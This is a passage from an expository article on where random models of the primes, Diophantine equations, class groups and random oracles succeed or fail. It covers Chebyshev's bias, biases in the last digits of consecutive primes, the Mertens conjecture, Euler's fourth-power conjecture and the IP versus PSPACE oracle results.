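The 1 comes from the squares. Every other term is a wave in ln x whose frequency γ is the imaginary part of a zero of L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. A zero is a complex number at which the function equals 0. The formula depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which for this function means that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Primes of the form 4n + 1 lead when the waves add up to less than −1. In 1999, Carter Bays and Richard Hudson used the waves to predict a change of lead near 1.4898 × 10^12, and a search later found it at 1,488,478,427,089.

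Littlewood showed in 1914 that primes of the form 4n + 1 take the lead infinitely often. In 1962, Knapowski and Turán conjectured that the percentage of numbers x at which they lead nevertheless tends to zero. This is false, because the percentage keeps fluctuating and has no limit. In 1994, Rubinstein and Sarnak's *Chebyshev's Bias* introduced a better measure, which weights each x by 1/x, so that the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 1 million to 10 million. By this measure, primes of the form 4n + 3 lead 99.59% of the time, compared with half the time in the coin model.

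The 99.59% figure depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis and on the assumption that the frequencies γ are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them with nonzero whole-number coefficients, such as 2γ₁ − 3γ₂ + γ₅, equals zero. The positions of the waves in their cycles then behave like independent random angles, so one can calculate how often the waves add up to less than −1. The calculation therefore still relies on independence, but between waves instead of between primes.

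Under the same two assumptions, Rubinstein and Sarnak proved that remainders that are not squares usually lead those that are, whatever the divisor. When the divisor is 3, remainder 2 leads 99.90% of the time and first loses the lead to remainder 1 at 608,981,813,029. But the difference between squares and non-squares does not explain every irregularity. When the divisor is 8, the remainders 3, 5 and 7 are all non-squares, and if any two are compared, each leads half the time. Yet Andrey Feuerverger and Greg Martin calculated that the order 3, 5, 7 (most primes first) occurs about 19.3% of the time and the order 5, 3, 7 only about 14.1%. If all six orders were equally likely, each would occur 16.7% of the time.

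### The last digits of consecutive primes

A much larger bias went largely unexplained until 2016. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the four endings are equally common in the long run. If the last digit of one prime gave no information about the next, each of the 16 possible pairs would occur about 6.25 million times among the first hundred million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, found these counts, here in millions:

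| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

If successive digits were independent, each count would have a standard deviation below 3,000, but the count for (1, 1) is 1.6 million below its expected value. Chebyshev's bias is far too small to cause this, and it would favour (3, 3) and (7, 7), which are the rarest pairs in the table.

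After a prime that ends in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come before the next number ending in 1, so each of them has an earlier chance to be the next prime. If every number with one of these four endings had the same chance of being prime as its neighbours, independently of them, the pair (1, 1) would occur about 5.1 million times, which accounts for most of the shortage. But this effect shrinks like 1/ln x as the primes grow and spread out, and Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan argue that the full bias shrinks more slowly, like (ln ln x)/ln x.

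They derive this rate from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. For n + h to be the next prime after n, both numbers must be prime and every number between them must be composite. Expanding the second condition gives a long sum over patterns of primes, and they use the singular series to estimate how often each pattern occurs. They keep the patterns of two primes and argue, without proof, that larger patterns contribute less.

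The singular series for pairs averages slightly less than 1, as the variance of prime counts already showed. Over all distances up to h, the total shortfall grows like ½ ln h. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan separated the distances by their last digit and found that the growing part of the shortfall comes entirely from the multiples of 10. Two primes have the same last digit exactly when their distance is a multiple of 10, so pairs with the same last digit are the ones that occur less often.

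Their conjectured count for each pair is

(li(x)/16) · (1 + c · (ln ln x)/ln x + …),

where li(x) is the integral ∫ dt/ln t from 2 to x, and c is −3/2 for a repeated digit and +1/2 for any other pair. The next term is of size 1/ln x and depends on the digits in a complicated way. For the first hundred million primes, which go up to about 2 billion, the term with c lowers the count of each repeated digit by 21%. The actual shortages are between 26% and 29%.

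The full formula, before this simplification, fits better. Up to 10^9, for example, there are 11.32 million pairs of consecutive primes that both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. An equal share would be 12.71 million, and the full formula gives 11.37 million.

If the conjecture is true, the independent model is still right in the limit, because (ln ln x)/ln x tends to zero. But the convergence is so slow that even at 10^100 the same term lowers the count of repeated digits by about 3.5%.

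The data are also misleading. In the table, a prime ending in 1 is followed by one ending in 7 more often than by one ending in 3, but the conjecture predicts the opposite order for large x. The order in the table holds for all x from 41,231 to about 5.08 × 10^11, then reverses, apparently for good. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan suspect that smaller terms, which they had not calculated, cause the early order.

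### Whether li(x) always overestimates the primes

The function li(x) estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. It is too high by 753 at x = 10^8 and by 1,932,355,207 at x = 10^22, and it is too high at every power of ten between them. Squares of primes are again the cause. Subtracting ½ li(√x), as Riemann's method suggests, gives an estimate that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. For example, it is 131 too high at 10^8 and 126,677,992 too low at 10^22.

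Littlewood proved in 1914 that li(x) − π(x) changes sign infinitely often, although one might guess from such data that it is always positive. This difference, divided by √x/ln x, is again 1 plus a sum of waves, whose frequencies now come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The smallest frequency is about 14.13, so even the largest wave never goes below −1/7. At least 21 waves must be near their lowest points at the same time to cancel the 1. Under the two assumptions described earlier, Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that π(x) is below li(x) 99.999973% of the time, by the same weighted measure.

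Stanley Skewes gave the first upper bound for the first reversal in 1933, 10^(10^(10^34)), assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Bays and Hudson lowered the bound to 1.3982 × 10^316 in 1999, and their calculation with the waves suggests that the first reversal is close to that number. Jan Büthe has ruled out any reversal up to 10^19, and Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen have proved there is one near 1.4 × 10^316, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page. An earlier reversal remains possible but seems unlikely.

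### The Mertens conjecture

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it equals the Liouville function λ(n), which is the +1 or −1 from the earlier sampling example. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x > 1, and the conjecture held in every case that anyone computed.

A random model gives the opposite answer. About 61% of whole numbers have no square factor, and if coin flips determined the sign of μ for each of them, |M(x)| would almost surely exceed √x infinitely often. te Riele (2015), in *The Mertens conjecture*, notes that A. E. Ingham raised serious doubts about the conjecture in 1942. Ingham had shown that M(x)/√x has no upper bound if the frequencies from the zeta function are linearly independent.

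Odlyzko and te Riele settled the question without that assumption in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985). M(x)/√x is also a sum of waves, and they used a lattice basis reduction algorithm to find places where many of the largest waves nearly peak together. They proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06√x for arbitrarily large x, but their proof does not identify a specific x.

The coin model gave the right answer about the conjecture but the wrong typical size for M(x). In the model, |M(x)| exceeds √x about a fifth of the time, so the computed values were good evidence against the model. But they were poor evidence for the conjecture, because it concerns the most extreme values, which occur only when many waves align.

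### What a numerical check can detect

Computation easily reveals a wrong constant, such as the missing factor of 1.32 in the first twin prime estimate, because the percentage error stays about the same as the count grows, while the random noise shrinks relative to the count.

Effects that grow like repeated logarithms can be impossible to detect by computation. Littlewood proved that primes of the form 4n + 1 will at times outnumber those of the form 4n + 3 by at least ½ · (√x/ln x) · ln ln ln x. Daniel Shanks remarked in 1959 that the factor ln ln ln x "goes to infinity with great dignity". It is 0.97 at a million and 1.37 at 10^22, so no feasible computation could distinguish it from a constant.

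The bias in last digits is easy to detect because it is large for small primes, but counts alone could not show that it eventually disappears. Searches can also fail simply because the smallest counterexample is very large, as happened with Euler's conjecture about fourth powers.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles

The Riemann hypothesis concerns only the zeta function, while the races between remainders need the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Levent Alpöge's proof of 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, covers both. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof of the original hypothesis the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).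 Rubinstein, who had assumed the generalized hypothesis with Sarnak in 1994, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof of the generalized version passed his own checks. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Littlewood's theorems and the disproof of the Mertens conjecture do not depend on either hypothesis. Several other results do, and some of them need further assumptions.

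| Result | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| For x ≥ 3, π(x) and li(x) differ by at most √x · ln x | Nothing |
| Gaps between primes up to x are at most of the order of √x · ln x | Nothing |
| Selberg's theorem that the Cramér model's count is right in almost all short intervals | Nothing |
| The lead of 4n + 3, divided by √x/ln x, has a limiting distribution | Nothing |
| The figures 99.59% and 99.999973% | Linear independence |
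| M(x)/√x is unbounded | Linear independence |
| The formula for consecutive last digits | A strong Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, and a proof that larger patterns contribute less |

The generalized hypothesis also rules out the exceptional zeros that complicated the proof of Maier's theorem, because such a zero would be a real number close to 1. This removes one reason to think that gaps in the random sieve might be far longer than (ln x)², though the sieve problem behind those gaps is still open. Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin showed in 2001 that some orders in the prime races would never occur if the generalized hypothesis failed in a particular way, a possibility that the proof of the hypothesis also excludes.

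Linear independence looks much harder to prove. *Chebyshev's bias for analytic L-functions* (2017) shows that a weaker version is enough to prove that the percentage of time for which 4n + 3 leads has a definite value. The full assumption would imply that all the zeros of the zeta function are simple, meaning that no two coincide. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) proves this for 67.25% of them without using the Riemann hypothesis, and results that do use it give only slightly more.

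## Equations whose algebra defeats the estimate

Random models of the primes leave out some regularities, but these mostly change an answer by a constant factor or by a correction that slowly shrinks. Heuristic estimates for equations can fail more completely, because an algebraic identity may relate all the solutions to one another. For a³ + b³ = c³, the usual heuristic gives probability 1 that a solution in positive whole numbers exists, but there is none.

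### The estimate for Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A heuristic estimate takes far less work than his proof. Christiano and colleagues fix a and let b be any whole number from 1 to a, so a^n + b^n is greater than a^n and at most 2a^n.

1. This range contains a^n whole numbers.
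2. Exactly a of them have the form a^n + b^n, one for each b.
3. About (2^(1/n) − 1) · a of them are nth powers, because c has to lie between a and 2^(1/n) · a.
4. If these two properties are independent, the expected number of coincidences is the product of the two counts divided by a^n, or about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

The expected number of solutions therefore behaves like the sum of 1/a^(n−2) over all a. For n = 2 every term is the same size, and the sum grows quickly. For n = 3 the sum of 1/a still goes to infinity, but only logarithmically. For larger n the sum is finite. Christiano and colleagues also treat different values of a as independent, and estimate that the probability of a solution is 1 for n = 2 and n = 3, 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger n together.

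The estimate for n = 4 changes little when refined. The smallest a with a fourth power in its range is 6, and the only candidate is 7⁴ = 2,401. Since 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, excluding this case lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so counting only those without a common factor lowers it to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Fourth powers also leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5. Allowing for this, much as the singular series does for primes, gives 2.2%.

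The same threshold appears in a theorem about random sets. Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some probabilistic remarks on Fermat's last theorem*, replaced the nth powers with an equally dense random sequence and let the exponent α be any real number above 1. If α is greater than 3, then almost surely only finitely many members of the sequence are sums of two others. If α is 3 or less, there are almost surely infinitely many. The cubes are the boundary case, α = 3, but they do not behave like the random sequences, and Erdős and Ulam remarked that they belong to "the exceptional set of measure 0".

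### Why the cubes are exceptional

The estimate for cubes predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. Under the model, the probability of finding none is about 5%, so the search alone would not have been much reason to abandon the model.

The decisive objection comes from algebra. If a³ + b³ = c³, then the numbers

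- x = a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹
- y = −a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹
- z = 3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶)

satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. To check this, write A for a³ and B for b³. Then x + y = 9AB(A + B), and expanding the cubes gives

x³ + y³ = 27AB(A + B)(A² + AB + B²)³.

Since A + B = c³, the right-hand side is the cube of z = 3abc(A² + AB + B²). If x or y is negative, moving its term to the other side of the equation gives a solution in positive numbers.

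One solution would therefore produce a much larger one, which would produce another, and so on. This already breaks the assumption that solutions at different sizes are independent. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis shows every large solution also comes from a smaller one in this way. Any solution would then lead back to a small one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

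The small numbers determine the outcome, so later ranges of a add no new chances. The heuristic reaches probability 1 because it wrongly treats each new range as a fresh chance.

The same algebra can also work in favour of solutions. The equation x³ + y³ = 9z³ has the same kind of logarithmic estimate, and it has the solution 1³ + 2³ = 9 · 1³. The formulas above still apply, and they turn this solution into

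919³ − 271³ = 9 · 438³.

Repeating the step gives infinitely many solutions, if we allow negative numbers. Both equations describe elliptic curves, where we can combine any two solutions to get a third. Some elliptic curves have infinitely many solutions without a common factor, while others have only finitely many. A logarithmic estimate may be reasonable for a typical cubic equation, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular equation has infinitely many such solutions. To repair the estimate, we have to account for the rule for combining solutions and check whether one solution generates infinitely many others.

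### Euler's conjecture about fourth powers

In 1772 Leonhard Euler proposed that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the heuristic predicts infinitely many, very sparsely spread. There are about N³ choices of a, b and c up to N, and a number near N⁴ is a fourth power with probability of the order of 1/N³, so each doubling of N should add about the same expected number of solutions. The cubes are borderline in the same way.

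For a long time, searches supported Euler's conjecture. MathWorld records that Morgan Ward found no solution with d up to 10,000 in 1948, and that Lander and colleagues extended this to 220,000 in 1967. Erdős and Ulam thought it possible that for every k ≥ 3 only finitely many kth powers are sums of k − 1 or fewer kth powers, even though their random sequences behave in the opposite way. By then L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin had found a counterexample to Euler's corresponding claim about fifth powers, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

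Noam Elkies settled the question for fourth powers in a paper of 1988, with the solution

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴.

Roger Frye then found the smallest one, after about 100 hours of computing on Connection Machines, a type of parallel supercomputer:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The earlier searches had stopped at about half the necessary size. Solutions stay rare at larger sizes. D. J. Bernstein lists only seven values of d below 21 million that have a solution without a common factor.

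Elkies found his solution by reducing the problem to elliptic curves. *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A^4+B^4+C^4=D^4* explains that his method turns each solution into infinitely many more, using the same kind of rule for combining solutions that applies to the cubes. Only the algebra distinguishes the two equations. In the 1970s, someone who knew just the estimates and the searches could not have told them apart, because both estimates predicted rare solutions and neither search had found any. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as the unusual case, and think that a prediction of very few solutions is usually correct.

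### Polynomials that never take prime values

A similar surprise occurred in the problem of how often a polynomial such as T² + 1 is prime when T is a whole number. Some polynomials have a local obstruction, meaning that one fixed prime divides every value. For example, T² − T + 2 is always even. If a polynomial has no local obstruction and does not factor, the Bateman–Horn conjecture predicts that it has infinitely many prime values. It also estimates how many occur up to a given bound on T, using a product over primes like the singular series. The conjecture has not been proved for any single polynomial of degree above 1.

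The same question makes sense for polynomials instead of whole numbers. Let F₂[u] be the set of polynomials in u whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. A polynomial in this set counts as prime if it is irreducible, meaning that it is not a product of two polynomials of lower degree. We can substitute a polynomial g(u) for T and ask how often the result is prime. Number theorists often test conjectures about whole numbers in such settings because proofs tend to be easier there, and the Bateman–Horn prediction is easy to translate.

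The translated prediction is sometimes completely wrong. *Prime specialization in genus 0* (Conrad, Conrad and Gross, 2008) cites the polynomial T⁸ + u³ over F₂[u], an example that goes back to Richard Swan. The polynomial has no local obstruction, because its values at T = 0 and T = 1 are u³ and u³ + 1, which have no common factor, but g⁸ + u³ is not prime for any g in F₂[u].

The proof depends on the number of irreducible factors, which is even whenever g has degree at least 1 and constant term 1. Swan's method finds the parity of this number without factoring, using the discriminant, which is the product of the squared differences between a polynomial's roots. The method replaces the coefficients of a polynomial over F₂ with the ordinary integers 0 and 1 and computes the discriminant of the result. If this discriminant leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, the number of irreducible factors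 of the original polynomial has the same parity as its degree.

For g⁸ + u³, the calculation is short:

1. If g has constant term 0, then u³ divides g⁸ + u³. If g = 1, the value is u³ + 1 = (u + 1)(u² + u + 1). Neither case gives a prime.
2. Otherwise g has some degree n ≥ 1 and constant term 1. With integer coefficients, the derivative of g⁸ + u³ is 8g⁷g′ + 3u². The first part is a multiple of 8, so only 3u² matters.
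3. Up to a sign, which is + when the degree is 8n, the discriminant is the product of the derivative's values at the 8n roots. On division by 8 it leaves the same remainder as 3^(8n) times the square of the product of the roots.
4. The product of the roots is 1, because the constant term is 1, and 3^(8n) = 9^(4n) leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. So the discriminant does too.
5. The degree 8n is even, so the number of irreducible factors is even. A prime has exactly one factor, so g⁸ + u³ is not prime.

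For example, g = u + 1 gives u⁸ + u³ + 1, which factors as (u³ + u + 1)(u⁵ + u³ + u² + u + 1).

The derivative explains why this happens. Let p be the characteristic, the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0. The derivative of g^p is p · g^(p−1) · g′, which is 0 because p is 0 in characteristic p. If T appears in a polynomial only in powers of T^p, substituting g for T gives a polynomial whose derivative does not involve g′. The discriminant and the parity of the number of factors then depend on g in a very regular way. When p is odd, this parity depends only on the degree and on whether the discriminant is a square.

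Keith Conrad's *Irreducible Values of Polynomials* compares the predicted number of prime values with actual counts. For T¹⁰ + u over the field with 5 elements, replacing T with the polynomials g(u) of degree 16 should give about 7.6 billion prime values, but it gives none. For T³ + u over the field with 3 elements, the count is about as predicted when g has degree 9 or 11, about twice the prediction for degree 10, and zero for degree 12. The pattern then repeats every four degrees.

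The repaired conjecture takes the parity of the number of factors into account. The Möbius function μ works for these polynomials as it does for whole numbers, so wherever it is not 0, it is +1 for an even number of factors and −1 for an odd number. The original prediction implicitly assumes that the two signs are equally common. Conrad and his coauthors multiply it by

Λ = 1 − (the average of the nonzero values of μ),

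where the average is over all g of a given degree, after leaving out values that share a factor with a certain fixed polynomial. If every value has an even number of factors, Λ is 0. If every value has an odd number, Λ is 2. For T¹² + (u + 1)T⁶ + u⁴ over the field with 3 elements, μ is −1 twice as often as it is +1, so the average is −1/3 and Λ is 4/3. The actual counts exceed the original prediction by a factor of about 1.33.

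Conrad and colleagues proved that the parity follows such a periodic pattern for a large class of polynomials in T^p, but the corrected count of primes is a conjecture. They call the obstruction global because checking remainders one prime at a time would never reveal it. Swan published the example in the 1960s, but for about forty years nobody seems to have noticed that it contradicted the prediction.

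Conrad expects the original prediction to hold for polynomials that are not polynomials in T^p. *Möbius cancellation on polynomial sequences and the quadratic Bateman-Horn conjecture* (2020) proves it for such polynomials of degree 2 over certain finite fields. No comparable obstruction is known for whole numbers, but mathematicians cannot check for one in the same way, because they know of no formula that tells whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors without factoring it.

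### Random models of class groups

The random model of class groups was broadly right but needed several corrections. A number field extends the rational numbers by including roots of polynomials. In the field that includes √−5, factorization into primes is not unique, because 6 is both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of a field is a finite group that measures this failure, and its size, the class number, is 1 when factorization is unique. A field completely determines its class group, but across many fields the groups look random.

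For imaginary quadratic fields, which include √−d for some positive whole number d, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra reported in 1983 that 3 divides about 43% of class numbers and 5 divides about 23.5%, rather than the third and the fifth one might guess. They proposed a model for the part of the class group whose size is a power of an odd prime ℓ, in which each possible group A occurs with probability proportional to 1/|Aut(A)|. Here |Aut(A)| is the number of symmetries of A (ways to rearrange its elements that preserve its structure). The model predicts 44% for 3 and 24% for 5.

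Cohen and Lenstra already saw that real quadratic fields, which include √d instead, need different weights, 1/(|A| · |Aut(A)|). These lower the predicted figure for 3 to about 16%. Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics*, gives Benedict Gross's explanation. By analogy with other fields, the class group of a real quadratic field should resemble a random group after a randomly chosen element is set equal to the identity, which produces exactly these weights.

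In 1987, Cohen and Jacques Martinet extended the model to fields of higher degree and to extensions of fields other than the rationals. Two of the extended model's errors are especially instructive.

Roots of unity, numbers such as −1 or i that have some power equal to 1, can make a random model of class groups wrong. In 2008 Gunter Malle computed the 3-parts of class groups for quadratic extensions of the field that includes the cube roots of unity, and found that they did not follow the predicted distribution. Ellenberg explains why using the analogous fields built from polynomials over a finite field. In these fields, a pairing always links the ℓ-part of the class group to a second group. Usually the two groups are different, and the pairing does not restrict the class group. If the base field contains the ℓth roots of unity, the two groups are the same and the pairing relates the class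 group to itself, so a random group without such a pairing is the wrong model. In 2023 Will Sawin and Melanie Matchett Wood published a corrected model that accounts for which roots of unity the base field contains and the relations they impose.

The other error concerns the order in which the fields are counted. There are infinitely many, so a "random" field means one chosen from a finite list that keeps growing. The list is usually ordered by discriminant, a whole number that measures a field's size. Alex Bartel and Hendrik Lenstra showed in *On class groups of random number fields* (2018) that this order produces counterexamples. Some involve cyclic quartic fields, which have degree 4 and four symmetries, all obtained by repeating one of them. Each of these fields contains a quadratic field, and the same quadratic field can lie inside a fixed positive proportion of the list. For example,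 the quadratic field containing √229 has class number 3, and 3 divides the class number of every cyclic quartic field that contains it. A few small fields therefore keep affecting the average however long the list becomes.

The corrected conjecture orders the fields by the product of their ramified primes, which are the primes that divide the discriminant. According to Ellenberg, Sawin and Wood suggest that any natural order will work, provided that no single smaller field lies inside a positive proportion of the fields on the list. The corrected conjecture also covers only finitely many primes ℓ at a time, because Bartel and Lenstra found that the original could fail when it covered infinitely many.

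The model needs a separate correction for the prime 2. For quadratic fields, an argument that goes back to Gauss shows that the 2-part of the class group tends to grow with the number of prime factors of d, so it has no limiting distribution. Ellenberg calls the original model "catastrophically false" here. But keeping only the squares in the class group removes the part that Gauss's argument determines. Frank Gerth conjectured in 1987 that the model describes what remains, and Alexander Smith has now proved this for imaginary quadratic fields. In about 29% of them, nothing remains of the 2-part after this step.

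The evidence for odd primes is weaker. For the 3-parts of imaginary quadratic fields, mathematicians have proved the value of only one of the infinitely many averages that would together determine the distribution. Much more is known about the analogous fields over finite fields, where Aaron Landesman and Ishan Levy announced a proof in 2025 that each such average has the predicted value whenever the finite field is large enough. The required size depends on the average, so the proof covers only finitely many averages for any particular finite field.

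## Random oracles in complexity theory and cryptography

A random oracle is an imaginary public function whose values are chosen at random and then fixed. Anyone can submit an input and receive its value, but there is no other way to learn about the function. Complexity theorists, who study how much time or memory problems require, have used random oracles to guess how classes of problems are related. Cryptographers use them in place of hash functions such as SHA-256 when they prove that a scheme is secure.

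A random oracle that maps 256 bits to 256 bits is a table of 2^256 independent entries, or 2^264 bits in all. The code of SHA-256 fits in a few kilobytes. Both fields hoped that this difference would not matter, and made similar arguments:

| | Complexity theory | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | With probability 1, a relationship between two classes holds when all programs can query a random oracle | An efficient attacker who can query a random oracle has a negligible chance of breaking the scheme |
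| Presumption | A random oracle has no structure that could favour one class over the other | A good hash function has no structure that an efficient attacker could exploit |
| Conclusion | The relationship holds without an oracle | The scheme is secure with the hash function |

Neither conclusion is true in general. The theorems hold for almost all functions, but only countably many functions are computable, so the set of computable functions has probability 0. This set includes every real hash function and the constant function that represents having no oracle. A statement that is true for almost all functions can therefore be false for every computable one, just as Erdős and Ulam's theorem about random sequences was wrong for the cubes.

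### The random oracle hypothesis

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class of problems for which every no answer has such a proof. Whether P equals NP is an open question.

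In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. Random oracles give more consistent results. Kurtz, Mahaney and Royer (1991) point out in *Average Dependence and Random Oracles* that changing finitely many of an oracle's values leaves most relationships between complexity classes unchanged. By a theorem of Kolmogorov, each of these relationships therefore holds for a random oracle with probability either 0 or 1.

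Charles Bennett and John Gill showed in 1981 that P, NP and coNP all differ with probability 1 relative to a random oracle. Kurtz and colleagues give a simpler proof that NP and coNP differ. For each string x of n bits, they reserve 3n + 1 places in the oracle and read one bit from each. The problem is to decide whether a given string y of 3n + 1 bits matches the bits for some x. If y matches, x is a short proof of that. If it doesn't, a proof has to rule out all 2^n strings x, because the bits for one x give no information about the bits for another. A polynomial-time program checking the proof can examine the bits for only a tiny fraction of these strings.

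These results agreed with what most complexity theorists believed about the real classes, and Bennett and Gill proposed the random oracle hypothesis, under which relationships between natural classes that hold for almost all oracles also hold without an oracle. According to Kurtz and colleagues, the main intuition was that very good pseudorandom generators exist, and that replacing the random oracle with one should not change how the classes are related.

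Stuart Kurtz and others soon found counterexamples, but some used classes with unusual properties. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gave one involving two standard classes.

### IP and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a yes answer is right. The verifier can flip coins and ask the prover questions. It must accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 if the prover follows the protocol, and a false claim with probability below 1/3 whatever the prover does.

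For example, a prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 100 times in a row is 2^−100.

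In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Chang and colleagues proved that the two classes nevertheless differ for almost all oracles. Their proof uses an oracle that answers yes or no to each string, and asks whether the number of n-bit strings with the answer yes is odd. A program can solve this with little memory by querying the strings one at a time and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd. But no verifier can be reliably convinced of the answer:

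1. Suppose n is 100 and the verifier makes at most a million queries. There are about 10^30 strings, so the chance that the verifier queries a particular string is below 10^−24 on average.
2. Choose a string q that the verifier is very unlikely to query, and reverse the oracle's answer for q alone. An odd count becomes even.
3. If the prover could convince the verifier that the count was odd before the change, a dishonest prover can now behave exactly as if nothing had changed. The verifier can notice only by querying q, so it still accepts with probability above 1/3, although the claim is now false.
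4. The verifier therefore fails for at least one oracle in nearly every such pair. For large enough n, this means that it fails for more than a third of all oracles.
5. The same argument applies at infinitely many lengths n, so the probability that a given verifier works at all of them is 0. There are only countably many possible verifiers, so with probability 1 none of them works.

Chang and colleagues also proved that, for almost all oracles, IP does not even contain coNP. In a note also titled *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Goldreich (2003) calls this a "dramatic refutation" of the hypothesis, since IP does contain coNP without an oracle.

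### Why the proof of equality needs a formula

Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* examines why results such as Shamir's do not carry over to oracles. Shamir's proof turns a computation into a polynomial and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1.

The simplest case is counting how many settings of the variables make a logical formula true. The formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. A prover can convince a verifier that three of the four settings make it true:

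1. The prover adds up the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, which gives x + 1, and sends this to the verifier. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, where x + 1 is 6. The prover sends the original polynomial with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as required.
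3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, where 5 − 4y is −23. It then evaluates the original polynomial itself, and 5 + 7 − 35 is also −23.

A prover who claimed that the count was 4 would have to send a different line in step 1, and two different lines meet in at most one point. At a random x, the false line would almost certainly have the wrong value, so the prover would have to defend another false claim in step 2. The verifier would then almost certainly find a mismatch in step 3. With n variables, the protocol takes n such rounds, although there are 2^n settings to count. The real protocol picks its random values from a large finite set and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime.

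The verifier can take step 3 only because it has a formula that it can evaluate at points such as x = 5 and y = 7, where "or" is undefined. An oracle answers only queries made of zeros and ones, so the verifier has nothing to evaluate at such points. The method would work again if the verifier could also query a low-degree polynomial that matched the oracle's answers. Every ordinary computation breaks down into simple steps that can be written as low-degree polynomials, and this is the specific structure that random oracles lack.

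Whether two classes are equal relative to a random oracle can also depend on small details of their definitions. Chang and colleagues defined a class called IPP, in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2. To check a long computation, the verifier asks the prover for the computation's state at the halfway point, picks one half at random, and repeats this until a single step remains. If the claimed result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, but the chance of finding it may be exponentially small, which is enough for IPP but not for IP. IPP therefore equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. The random oracle hypothesis holds for IPP but fails for IP, even though the two classes are equal when there is no oracle.

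Kurtz and colleagues called the hypothesis "essentially dead" but still found the intuition behind it appealing. In their view, a random oracle provides pseudorandom functions far stronger than any likely to exist in reality. Oracles still help complexity theorists rule out methods of proof. Since some oracles make P and NP equal and others make them different, no argument that works for every oracle can settle whether P equals NP.

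### How a security proof uses a random oracle

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out the cryptographic version in 1993. A designer first proves that a scheme is secure when everyone, including the attacker, can query a random oracle. The designer then replaces the oracle with a real hash function, a step called instantiation.

A digital signature scheme based on the RSA cryptosystem shows how such a proof works. The public key consists of a large number N and an exponent e. The signature on a message m is the e-th root of its hash H(m), in arithmetic modulo N. The signer can compute such roots because they know the prime factors of N, and cryptographers assume that nobody else can do so efficiently. The proof shows that anyone able to forge signatures could also compute roots:

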